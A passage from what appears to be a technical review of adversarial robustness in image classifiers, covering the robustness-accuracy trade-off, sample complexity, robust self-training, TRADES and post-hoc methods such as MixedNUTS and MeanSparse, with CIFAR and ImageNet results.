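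Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. On the remaining 9,273 images, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between them stays at about 17 percentage points, so invalid images help explain why neither reaches 100%, but not why the network does worse than people.

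## Why can adversarial training lose accuracy when a robust and accurate classifier exists?

Adversarial training can fit its training data perfectly and still do worse than standard training on new inputs. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) report a CIFAR-10 network that classified every training image correctly, with and without an attack. On test images, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network with standard training, and its robust accuracy was 45.8%. Training therefore found a rule that was both accurate and robust on the training images, but the rule did not generalise well to new images. This suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on the amount of training data, unlike the trade-offs in the previous section, which persist with unlimited data.

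### Correct examples that make predictions worse

A year later, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that extra training examples can raise the standard risk even if their labels are correct. They studied linear regression without noise, where the true target is θ\*·x, the model predicts θ·x, and the standard risk is the mean squared error. There are fewer training examples than coefficients, so many choices of θ fit the data exactly. The learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, the minimum-norm solution. Similarly, many parameter settings of a large neural network fit its training data, and the training procedure determines which one the network ends up with.

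Their simplest example has three independent features with mean zero and true coefficients (1, 0, 1). The first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 10.

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. It fixes the third coefficient at 1 but gives no information about the other two, so the minimum-norm solution sets them to zero. The first coefficient is then wrong by 1, and the standard risk is 1² × 1 = 1.
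2. Now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose true target is also 1. The first two coefficients must add up to 1, and the shortest solution makes each of them 0.5.
3. The error in the first coefficient has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to 0.5. The standard risk is now 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75.

The extra example halves the coefficients' total squared distance from their true values. The risk still rises because the minimum-norm rule weights all coefficients equally, while an error in the second coefficient adds ten times as much to the risk as an equal error in the first. If the true second coefficient is zero, the extra example raises the risk whenever the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's.

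Theorem 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues gives the general formula. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. The original data leave part of θ\* undetermined. Call the portion of it that the extra examples determine v, and the portion that remains undetermined w. The coefficients are wrong by v + w before the extra examples and by w afterwards, so

standard risk before − standard risk after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

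The term vᵀΣv is the benefit of learning v, and it is never negative. The extra examples raise the risk if the other term is negative and larger in size than this benefit. In the example, v is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w is (0.5, −0.5, 0). The two terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the risk rises by 1.75.

Extra examples are safe, meaning that they cannot raise the standard risk, under any of these conditions:

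- Σ is the identity matrix, so errors in all directions cost the same. If both variances in the example were 1, the risk would fall from 1 to 0.5.
- The original and extra examples together determine every coefficient. Adding (1, −1, 0) as well would bring the risk to zero.
- There is one extra example, and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ, which here means along one of the axes. Adding (1, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0) would also bring the risk to zero.

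The 2019 paper gives an example closer to adversarial training. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a perturbation moves an input slightly to one side without changing its target. The true function is therefore a staircase, with a flat step around each whole number. But a straight line through the middle of the steps is almost always right, because inputs between whole numbers are rare. With 40 examples, standard training finds roughly this line, while adversarial training has to fit a flat step around every training point, and the resulting curve generalises poorly. With 25,000 examples, the training set contains every whole number, and adversarial training gives the lower standard risk.

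The loss in this problem is convex, so a failure of optimisation can't explain the result. The result depends on the robust function being more complicated than the line. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true function flat, adversarial training was better at every sample size. On subsets of CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between the two training methods shrank as the training set grew, as in the staircase problem. They extrapolate that enough data would close the gap, but some of it remained with the full dataset.

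### Robust self-training

If the harm comes from choosing the wrong solution among those that fit, unlabelled inputs can help, because they show how much the features vary. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, uses them in two steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled data in the standard way, and use its predictions as labels for a large set of unlabelled inputs.
2. Run adversarial training on the labelled and the newly labelled inputs together.

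In the linear setting, Raghunathan and colleagues consider every θ that fits the labelled data and whose prediction for each input stays the same when that input is perturbed. Robust self-training selects the θ among these whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's. By their Theorem 2, the selected θ has standard risk no higher than the standard model's, and its adversarial risk equals its own standard risk. The theorem assumes noise-free linear targets, unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the true target.

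The three-feature example can illustrate this. Suppose an adversary may add (1, 1, −1) to any input or subtract it. This never changes the true target, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and it turns the training example (0, 0, 1) into the extra example (1, 1, 0). For Gaussian features, the risks are:

| Training method | Coefficients | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.60 |
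| With perturbed copies | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Robust self-training also requires the first two coefficients to add up to 1, but it keeps its predictions close to the standard model's instead of keeping the coefficients small. It therefore puts little weight on the second feature, because changing that feature's coefficient would alter the predictions most.

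Raghunathan and colleagues then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
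| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy for PGD and TRADES, so raising one doesn't always lower the other. Another method used the same unlabelled images without assigning them labels, and only trained the network to keep its predictions on them constant under perturbation. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy but only 83.2% clean accuracy, which suggests that the standard model's labels matter.

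However, the guarantee in Theorem 2 did not hold for these networks. The best clean accuracy with robust self-training was 3.4 points below that of standard training and 4.6 points below that of standard self-training, the fairer comparison because both methods used the same images. At smaller budgets, robust self-training with PGD had higher clean accuracy than standard training, whatever the number of labelled images. It also helped with rotated and shifted images, for which robust training did not reduce accuracy.

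These figures date from 2020, and training on more data has since raised both accuracies considerably. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes later CIFAR-10 work that trained on large sets of synthetic images. One such network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under the stricter AutoAttack.

### How many examples does robust learning need?

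The minimum-norm example explains how clean accuracy can fall. A separate question is why robust accuracy is so low on test images when it is perfect on training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one.

They used two Gaussian classes with opposite means. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the average of the results as the weights of a linear classifier. As an illustration, suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a class mean of size 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 6. For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, half the size of the class mean, the approximate risks are:

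| Training examples | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 91% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 14% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

With a single training example, the learned weights are mostly noise. On ordinary inputs, the noise largely cancels across the 10,000 features. But an adversary moves every feature against the sign of its weight, so the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, where the noise does not cancel.

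For d features and noise of order d^(1/4), Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for a standard risk of 1%, while an adversarial risk of 1% takes about ε²√d examples when ε is a small constant. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected adversarial risk close to 50%, because so few examples give only weak evidence about the class mean. If the best estimate of every coordinate of the mean is smaller than ε, the adversary can subtract the whole estimated mean, leaving the learner with no information to tell the classes apart. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, calls the difference between the two sample requirements the sample complexity gap.

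The gap depends on the distribution. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a layer that imitates this rounding considerably reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, with over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

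*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives an example with a much wider gap. All features except the last are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule φ maps them to the label. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number, so its sign is enough to classify accurately. But an adversary can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute φ from the other features, and each training example gives the value of φ for only one combination of them.

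The construction uses 23 features for 50,000 training examples. The first 22 features have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training data cover at most 1.2% of them. Any learner can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. Each additional feature doubles the number of examples needed.

Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same structure in CIFAR-10, although real images do not follow arbitrary rules. They split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left only about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy. A robust classifier can make little use of such small variations. When they kept only the 16 largest and 2,560 smallest components, standard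 training reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy.

They also varied the size of the training set while keeping computation constant. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less.

### Is adversarial training a poor use of the data?

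Two papers from 2026 show that these gaps are a property of particular distributions, not of robust learning in general. Both use the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. In the worst case, ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that robust learning needs no more than that, up to a constant factor, whatever perturbations the adversary uses. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had proved this slightly earlier for families that contain a classifier with zero adversarial risk.

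These results don't contradict the earlier ones. The VC dimension of linear classifiers grows in proportion to d, so the worst-case bound is far above the number of examples the Gaussian problem requires, which is one for standard learning and roughly √d for robust learning. In the construction by Prach and Lampert, φ can be any rule, so the VC dimension is itself exponential in the number of features.

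Adversarially training a single model does not achieve the new bounds. In theory, it amounts to choosing the classifier in a family that makes the fewest errors on the training data under attack. Montasser et al. showed in 2019 that this can fail with any amount of data, even for a family with a VC dimension of 1. The new methods instead use bagging, which trains many robust models on random samples of the training data and combines their predictions by voting.

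Voting helps because an adversary needs only one perturbation that fools the model, and a single model may be vulnerable in this way on many new inputs. But if models trained on different samples are fooled by different perturbations, any given perturbation fools only a few of them, and the majority is still right.

Montasser proved that robust learning of some families of classifiers requires a number of training runs exponential in the VC dimension, no matter how much data there is, whereas three runs are enough for ordinary learning. For robust learning of linear classifiers, a number proportional to the VC dimension is enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave using these ideas to improve adversarial training for future work.

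### Could the models be too simple?

A robust classifier may exist but lie outside the family that training searches. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) argues that a robust rule must exist, since people classify images robustly, and that its absence from that family could explain the trade-off.

In Nakkiran's first construction, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 40,000 features, a linear classifier that adds them up has a standard risk of about 0.003%. The sum favours the correct class by 800 on average, but an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the adversary shift it by 20,000, so the classifier is almost always wrong under attack. A linear classifier that uses only one feature errs 49% of the time with or without the attack. Nakkiran proved that linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1 face this kind of trade-off. A nonlinear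 classifier that rounds each feature before adding them up avoids it.

The second construction has the same structure as Prach and Lampert's, with one tiny feature that reveals the label and many large features that determine it through a rule. Here the rule is hard to compute even if the classifier's designer knows it. No algorithm can compute it much better than guessing in less than exponential time, so a robust classifier would have to be enormously complex.

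Evidence from CIFAR-10 counts against this explanation, at least for the original 50,000 training images, because networks fit them perfectly under attack. Prach and Lampert trained a network to almost perfect certified accuracy on these images even at an ℓ2 budget of 1, about seven times their usual budget. As they point out, this shows only that the network had enough capacity for the training images. A rule that works for all images may need a larger network, and they expect larger models to help once datasets are much bigger.

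### When more data or longer training does harm

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, examined whether more data always improves the clean performance of an adversarially trained model. For two Gaussian classes and a linear loss, they describe three regimes, which depend on how the ℓ∞ budget compares with the size of the class mean in each feature:

- For budgets well below the class mean, more data always lowers the clean loss.
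- For budgets just below it, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again as data is added.
- For budgets at or above it, more data raises the loss from some point on.

The proof of the middle regime has a flaw. When a feature's average in the training data is positive but smaller than the budget, the proof's formula for the trained weights gives that feature a full-sized weight of the wrong sign, even though a weight of zero has a lower adversarial loss. With that correction, the clean loss falls steadily for every budget below the class mean, and the middle regime disappears. A simulation by Min and colleagues still provides some evidence for it. They used a one-feature problem with the error rate as the loss, and when the class mean was 1, the error rose and then fell for budgets between 0.7 and 1.

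Another of their examples shows why large budgets reduce accuracy. Each column contains a point of class +1 at height μ and a point of class −1 at height −μ. The boundary starts at height zero, where it separates the classes perfectly, and training moves it no more than necessary. If the budget exceeds 2μ, protecting a training point of class +1 pushes the boundary below −μ in that column, so the classifier gets the column's other point wrong. Columns without training data remain correct, so the clean error grows as the training set reaches more columns. But with a budget this large, a perturbation can turn a point of one class into a point of the other, so no classifier is both accurate and robust, and the trade-off persists with unlimited data. Only smaller budgets are relevant to cases where such a classifier exists.

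Longer training can also make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described "robust overfitting", in which the error under attack on test images reaches a minimum partway through adversarial training and then rises, while the training loss continues to fall. The table compares the most robust version of each network during training with the final version, under ℓ∞ attacks at the usual budgets.

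| Dataset | Robust error, most robust version | Robust error, final | Clean error, most robust version | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the clean error was slightly lower at the end of training. ImageNet was the exception, though its errors fluctuated widely. Robust overfitting therefore helps explain low robust accuracy, but usually not the loss of clean accuracy.

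The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early. With early stopping, plain PGD training produced networks as robust as those from TRADES, whose published result also came from a network that had not finished training. Weight penalties and common forms of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Rice and colleagues got better results by combining early stopping with additional unlabelled images, which reduced the robust error of a smaller CIFAR-10 network from 46.7% to 40.2%. Larger networks were also more robust, although they overfitted too. The cause is still a research question. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on the stability of training, its dynamics and the complexity of what the network represents.

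### Telling the explanations apart

If models are too simple, they should fail to fit their training data under attack, and enlarging them should help more than adding data. Models do fit the original CIFAR-10 training set under attack, so capacity is not the main limit there. Capacity may matter again with large synthetic datasets, where *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that robustness grows with both dataset size and model size.

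If training favours the wrong solutions, as Raghunathan and colleagues argue, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and standard training should shrink towards zero as labelled data grows, and adding unlabelled inputs should have much of the same effect. If the trade-off is inherent, the gap should level off above zero. The CIFAR-10 experiments show a shrinking gap but stop at 50,000 labelled images. None of the 186 robust models in Bunzel's survey matches the best standard model in clean accuracy, but the models differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not show whether the trade-off is inherent.

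A better test would be to train the same architectures with both methods on increasingly large samples from one source, using a perturbation budget too small to change what people see. At 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 7.3% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid after an attack, so part of the gap at that budget might remain with any amount of data.

A shortage of data in the sense of Schmidt and colleagues would limit every training method equally, so on a fixed dataset no change of method should raise robust accuracy beyond a certain point. Current methods have not reached that point. Early stopping raised robust accuracy without new data, and Yang and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved both clean and robust test accuracy for TRADES and robust self-training. Bagging could provide another test. Several robust networks would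 each be trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and their majority vote would be compared with a single network trained on all of it. A large gain would mean that single-model training leaves some of the information in the data unused. If there were no gain, the networks would probably share the same weak spots.

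## How much clean accuracy does robust training cost in practice, and what reduces the cost?

Published robust image classifiers are, on average, 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than standard networks with the same architecture. The gap depends mainly on the dataset and the perturbation budget. Newer methods have narrowed it, although some reported improvements are due in large part to larger networks, extra data or testing against weak attacks.

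### The gap on RobustBench

Papers on new defences usually report the defended network's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy that standard training would have produced. Bunzel looked for this figure for 186 robust models on RobustBench. He found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture for 90 of them, used a related architecture for another 94 (such as a 40-layer network in place of a 70-layer one), and found no match for two. The gaps in the table are mean differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

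| Setting | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

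The accuracy gap between robust models and the best standard model overstates the effect of robust training, because the best standard models also have different architectures and often far more training data. Bunzel excluded models flagged as using extra data, but the best accuracy stayed the same on every dataset. The flags are evidently unreliable, since the best ImageNet accuracy is still the 91.0% set by CoCa, which was trained on huge numbers of captioned images. Comparing each robust model with the best standard model of its own year also changes the gap little, because the records are several years old.

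The matched average for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, is probably too high. Bunzel reports a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a gap of 20.21 points for the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. In the same survey, a standard WideResNet-28-10, a common large network, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap only 5.6 points. The exact matches avoid this problem, so their average of 14.0 points is safer, though it is based on only ten models.

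A few robust models have slightly higher clean accuracy than their references. On ImageNet, one is 0.39 points more accurate than a reference with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, two are more accurate by 0.40 and 0.17 points, but both comparisons use a substitute architecture. Differences this small could easily come from other details of training.

Even an exact match doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the ℓ∞ settings used extra data, and the ImageNet references come from a training recipe that has since been improved. Both make the robust models look better by comparison, so adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy somewhat more than the table shows.

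Robust training has come to sacrifice less clean accuracy over time. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the mean rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024. According to Bunzel's July 2026 survey, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

### How the cost grows with the budget

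A more controlled way to measure the loss of clean accuracy is to train one architecture on one dataset several times, changing only the perturbation budget. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) did this with PGD training on three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. It used WideResNet-28-10 and the smaller ResNet-18. The table shows clean accuracy.

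| Training budget (ℓ∞) | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, large | CIFAR-100, small | CIFAR-100, large | Tiny-ImageNet, small | Tiny-ImageNet, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 95.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% | 60.4% | 69.8% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 69.8% | 74.5% | 60.2% | 69.1% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 93.2% | 66.1% | 71.4% | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 90.9% | 61.1% | 67.2% | 55.4% | 64.4% |
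| 8/255 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 55.6% | 60.2% | 51.5% | 59.8% |

At 8/255, robust training lowers clean accuracy by 9 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and by 18 to 20 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has fewer examples and more classes to be confused with. These drops are larger than Bunzel's averages, which include models with better training methods and more data.

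Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy much less when the perturbation budget is small. On CIFAR-10, training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points for the small network and 0.7 points for the large one. It also raises the small network's accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget from 27.8% to 83.7%. Applications that only need protection against very small changes can therefore avoid most of the clean accuracy loss seen at 8/255.

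All these figures are averages over whole test sets, which can hide large differences between classes. In Dobriban and colleagues' Gaussian example with unequal classes, switching from the Bayes classifier to the optimal robust classifier lowers overall accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. But the error rate rises from 38% to 65% on the rare class and falls from 4.5% to 0.9% on the common class.

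### TRADES and its tuning weight

Some methods only move a model along the existing trade-off, gaining robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy or the reverse. Others improve one without a comparable loss in the other. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues derived from their split of adversarial risk into standard risk and boundary error, was designed to control the trade-off directly. It minimises

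E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes.

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, which rewards clean accuracy. The second penalizes differences between the network's predictions on the unaltered image and on its worst perturbed version. This term does not involve the label y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. PGD training has no such weight because it uses a single term, the loss on the perturbed image measured against the correct label.

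Each training step works as follows:

1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to each image. Without it the two predictions would be identical, and the gradient of the second term would be zero.
2. Take several PGD steps that increase the difference between the two predictions, staying within the budget.
3. Update the network's parameters to lower the weighted sum of both terms.

A two-class example shows the effect of the weight 1/λ. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on an ordinary image and 0.60 under attack, while another gives it 0.75 in both cases. The first term is 0.105 for the first network and 0.288 for the second. If we measure the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree, the second term is 0.226 for the first network and zero for the second. The first network therefore has the lower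 objective when 1/λ is below about 0.81, and the second does when it is above.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same data and attack throughout (PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.031, about 8/255):

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
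| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 15.0 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount but raises robust accuracy by only 2.4 points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

It is less clear whether TRADES also improves on the trade-off of PGD training. Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES, on a larger network with a weight of 1, reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for PGD training. But Wang, Ye and colleagues retrained both methods on CIFAR-10 for *Robust Alignment* (2026) and tested them with AutoAttack. TRADES had 0.9 points more robust accuracy than PGD training on both ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower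 on the first and 2.1 points lower on the second. Hou and Liu also cite a 2020 finding by Gowal and colleagues that changing the budget in plain adversarial training gives comparable trade-offs. The main benefit of TRADES seems to be that it makes it convenient to choose a point on the trade-off curve.

### Training on generated images

More training images can raise both clean and robust accuracy, as robust self-training did with unlabelled photographs. When no more photographs are available, a generative model can generate more images. Recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The diffusion model learns from the original training set, and the classifier is then adversarially trained on both the original and the generated images.

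The strongest models of 2023 were trained on generated images. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-70-16 by Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% under AutoAttack. PGD training on the original images gave the WideResNet-28-10 of Wang, Ye and colleagues 60.0% and 27.3%. But the first network is also much bigger and used a different training procedure, so the gains can't all be attributed to generated images. A fair estimate of the clean accuracy still lost to robust training would also need a standard network trained on the same generated images, since they might improve its accuracy too.

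Training on generated images hasn't closed the gap between training and test accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the CIFAR-10 version of the same network correctly classifies 94.7% of the original training images under a PGD attack that adjusts its own step size, but only 73.5% of the test images. On unaltered images, its accuracy is 99.4% on the training set and 93.3% on the test set. Most of its test errors under attack therefore come from a failure to generalise to new images.

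### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

One can combine a standard network with a robust one instead of training a single network for both clean accuracy and robustness. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) first sets the standard network's probability to 1 for its top class and 0 for all others. It then takes a weighted average of the two networks' class probabilities, giving the robust network a weight α of at least one half.

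If the two networks disagree, the mixture follows the robust network only when that network's probability for its top class exceeds its probability for the standard network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.6, the required lead is 0.67.

- If the robust network gives "cat" a probability of 0.80 and "dog" 0.10, the mixture gives "cat" 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 and "dog" 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46. It answers "cat".
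- If the robust network gives "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.30, the mixture gives "cat" 0.30 and "dog" 0.58. It answers "dog".

Combining a standard network with a robust one helps because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues found that this holds even when the correct predictions are on attacked images and the wrong ones are on ordinary images. On ordinary images, the standard network can then correct many of the robust network's low-confidence mistakes. Under attack, the standard network is nearly always wrong, but the robust network is often confident enough to determine the combined prediction.

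MixedNUTS increases this difference in confidence without retraining either network. It rescales the robust network's scores, pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power, which widens large gaps between scores and narrows small ones. It sets the three parameters of this transformation by searching over 512 combinations and finds a matching α, using the results of one attack on a small set of images.

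| Dataset | Robust network alone, clean | Mixture, clean | Robust network alone, AutoAttack | Mixture, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% | 95.19% | 71.07% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.67% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% | 81.48% | 59.56% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses only 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to target the mixture, including the step where the standard network's vote blocks the gradient. But the images that the mixture classifies correctly only because of the standard network usually remain vulnerable to attack, so the boundary error rises from 32.6% to 41.3%.

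The comparison in the table isn't controlled, because the standard networks had extra training data and running two networks takes at least 25% more computation than running the robust network alone. A fairer test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images mixed two TRADES networks with the same architecture, one with a weight of 0 and the other with a weight of 6. The mixtures gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than single TRADES networks with intermediate weights. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the smaller one, although Bai and colleagues hadn't adjusted its training to its size. This test suggests that mixing itself helps, but the gains on the full datasets may partly reflect the extra data.

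### Blocking small variations in a trained network

MeanSparse also leaves a network's weights alone, but it raises robust accuracy instead of clean accuracy. A neural network computes many intermediate values, called features, which convolutional networks group into channels. Amini and colleagues run the training set through an adversarially trained network once and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. Before each activation function (the nonlinear step after a layer), they then replace a feature value a according to the rule

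new value = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise,

where α is a threshold shared by all channels. This has nothing to do with the mixing weight α in MixedNUTS.

The idea is that small deviations from the mean carry little information about the class, but an adversary can push many of them in the same direction. Blocking them removes some of the adversary's means of changing the output. With a suitable α, the effect on clean accuracy is tiny:

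| Setting | Clean, before | Clean, after | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.68% | 93.63% | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.54% | 95.49% | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 75.22% | 75.17% | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.92% | 78.86% | 59.56% | 62.12% |

This comparison is unusually clean because the architecture, data, attack and weights are the same before and after. The first row starts from the network by Bartoldson and colleagues. All four results were records on RobustBench.

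The gradient is zero where the rule outputs a constant, so gradient-based attacks may fail even if the network is no more robust. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two checks on a ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, robust accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.3% at α = 0.2. They also designed an attack that accounts for where the blocking occurs and avoids changes that it would erase. Robust accuracy under this attack was 53.6%, compared with 51.6% for the original network.

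Some of the improvement therefore remains after both checks. But the specially designed attack still follows the gradient of the blocked network, and they tested it only on the small network. A stronger attack would replace the flat part of the rule with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and might reduce the gain further. The technique also needs a robust network to start from. On a standard ResNet-18, it raised accuracy at 1/255 from 49.1% to 52.1%, but accuracy at 4/255 stayed at practically zero.

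### One network for several budgets

Hou and Liu try to avoid choosing a single training budget. Their Threat Conditional Network takes the budget ε as a second input. A small added network converts ε into a scale and a shift for each channel, so the same weights can behave differently at different budgets. This adds 4.6% to a ResNet-18's parameter count. During training, the budget varies at random, and zero is the most common value, accounting for about 43% of draws in the main CIFAR-10 version with ResNet-18.

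The table compares this network with five separately trained ResNet-18 networks, each tested at the budget it was trained for. The network with the extra input receives the correct budget each time.

| Test budget | Separate networks, AutoAttack | One network told the budget, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| 1/255 | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| 2/255 | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% | 54.7% |
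| 8/255 | 31.3% | 25.3% |

Hou and Liu's network reaches 45.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, against 43.1% for the separate networks, but it is six points worse under AutoAttack, and 13 points worse on WideResNet-28-10. These results contradict their conclusion that it matches or beats the separate networks under every attack. Their ResNet-18 baselines are also weak, since Wang, Ye and colleagues reached 46.7% under AutoAttack with PGD training on that architecture.

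A more basic problem is that the clean accuracy of 93.9% and the robust accuracy of 25.3% come from different settings of the network's budget input, whereas adversarial risk is defined for one fixed classifier that doesn't know whether an input has been altered. If the budget input stays at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.4%, still 3.4 points above that of the separate network trained at 8/255. If it stays at zero, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is only 11.7%. The method could be useful where the operator knows the level of threat, but Hou and Liu leave unknown threats to future work.

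### Treating images near the boundary differently

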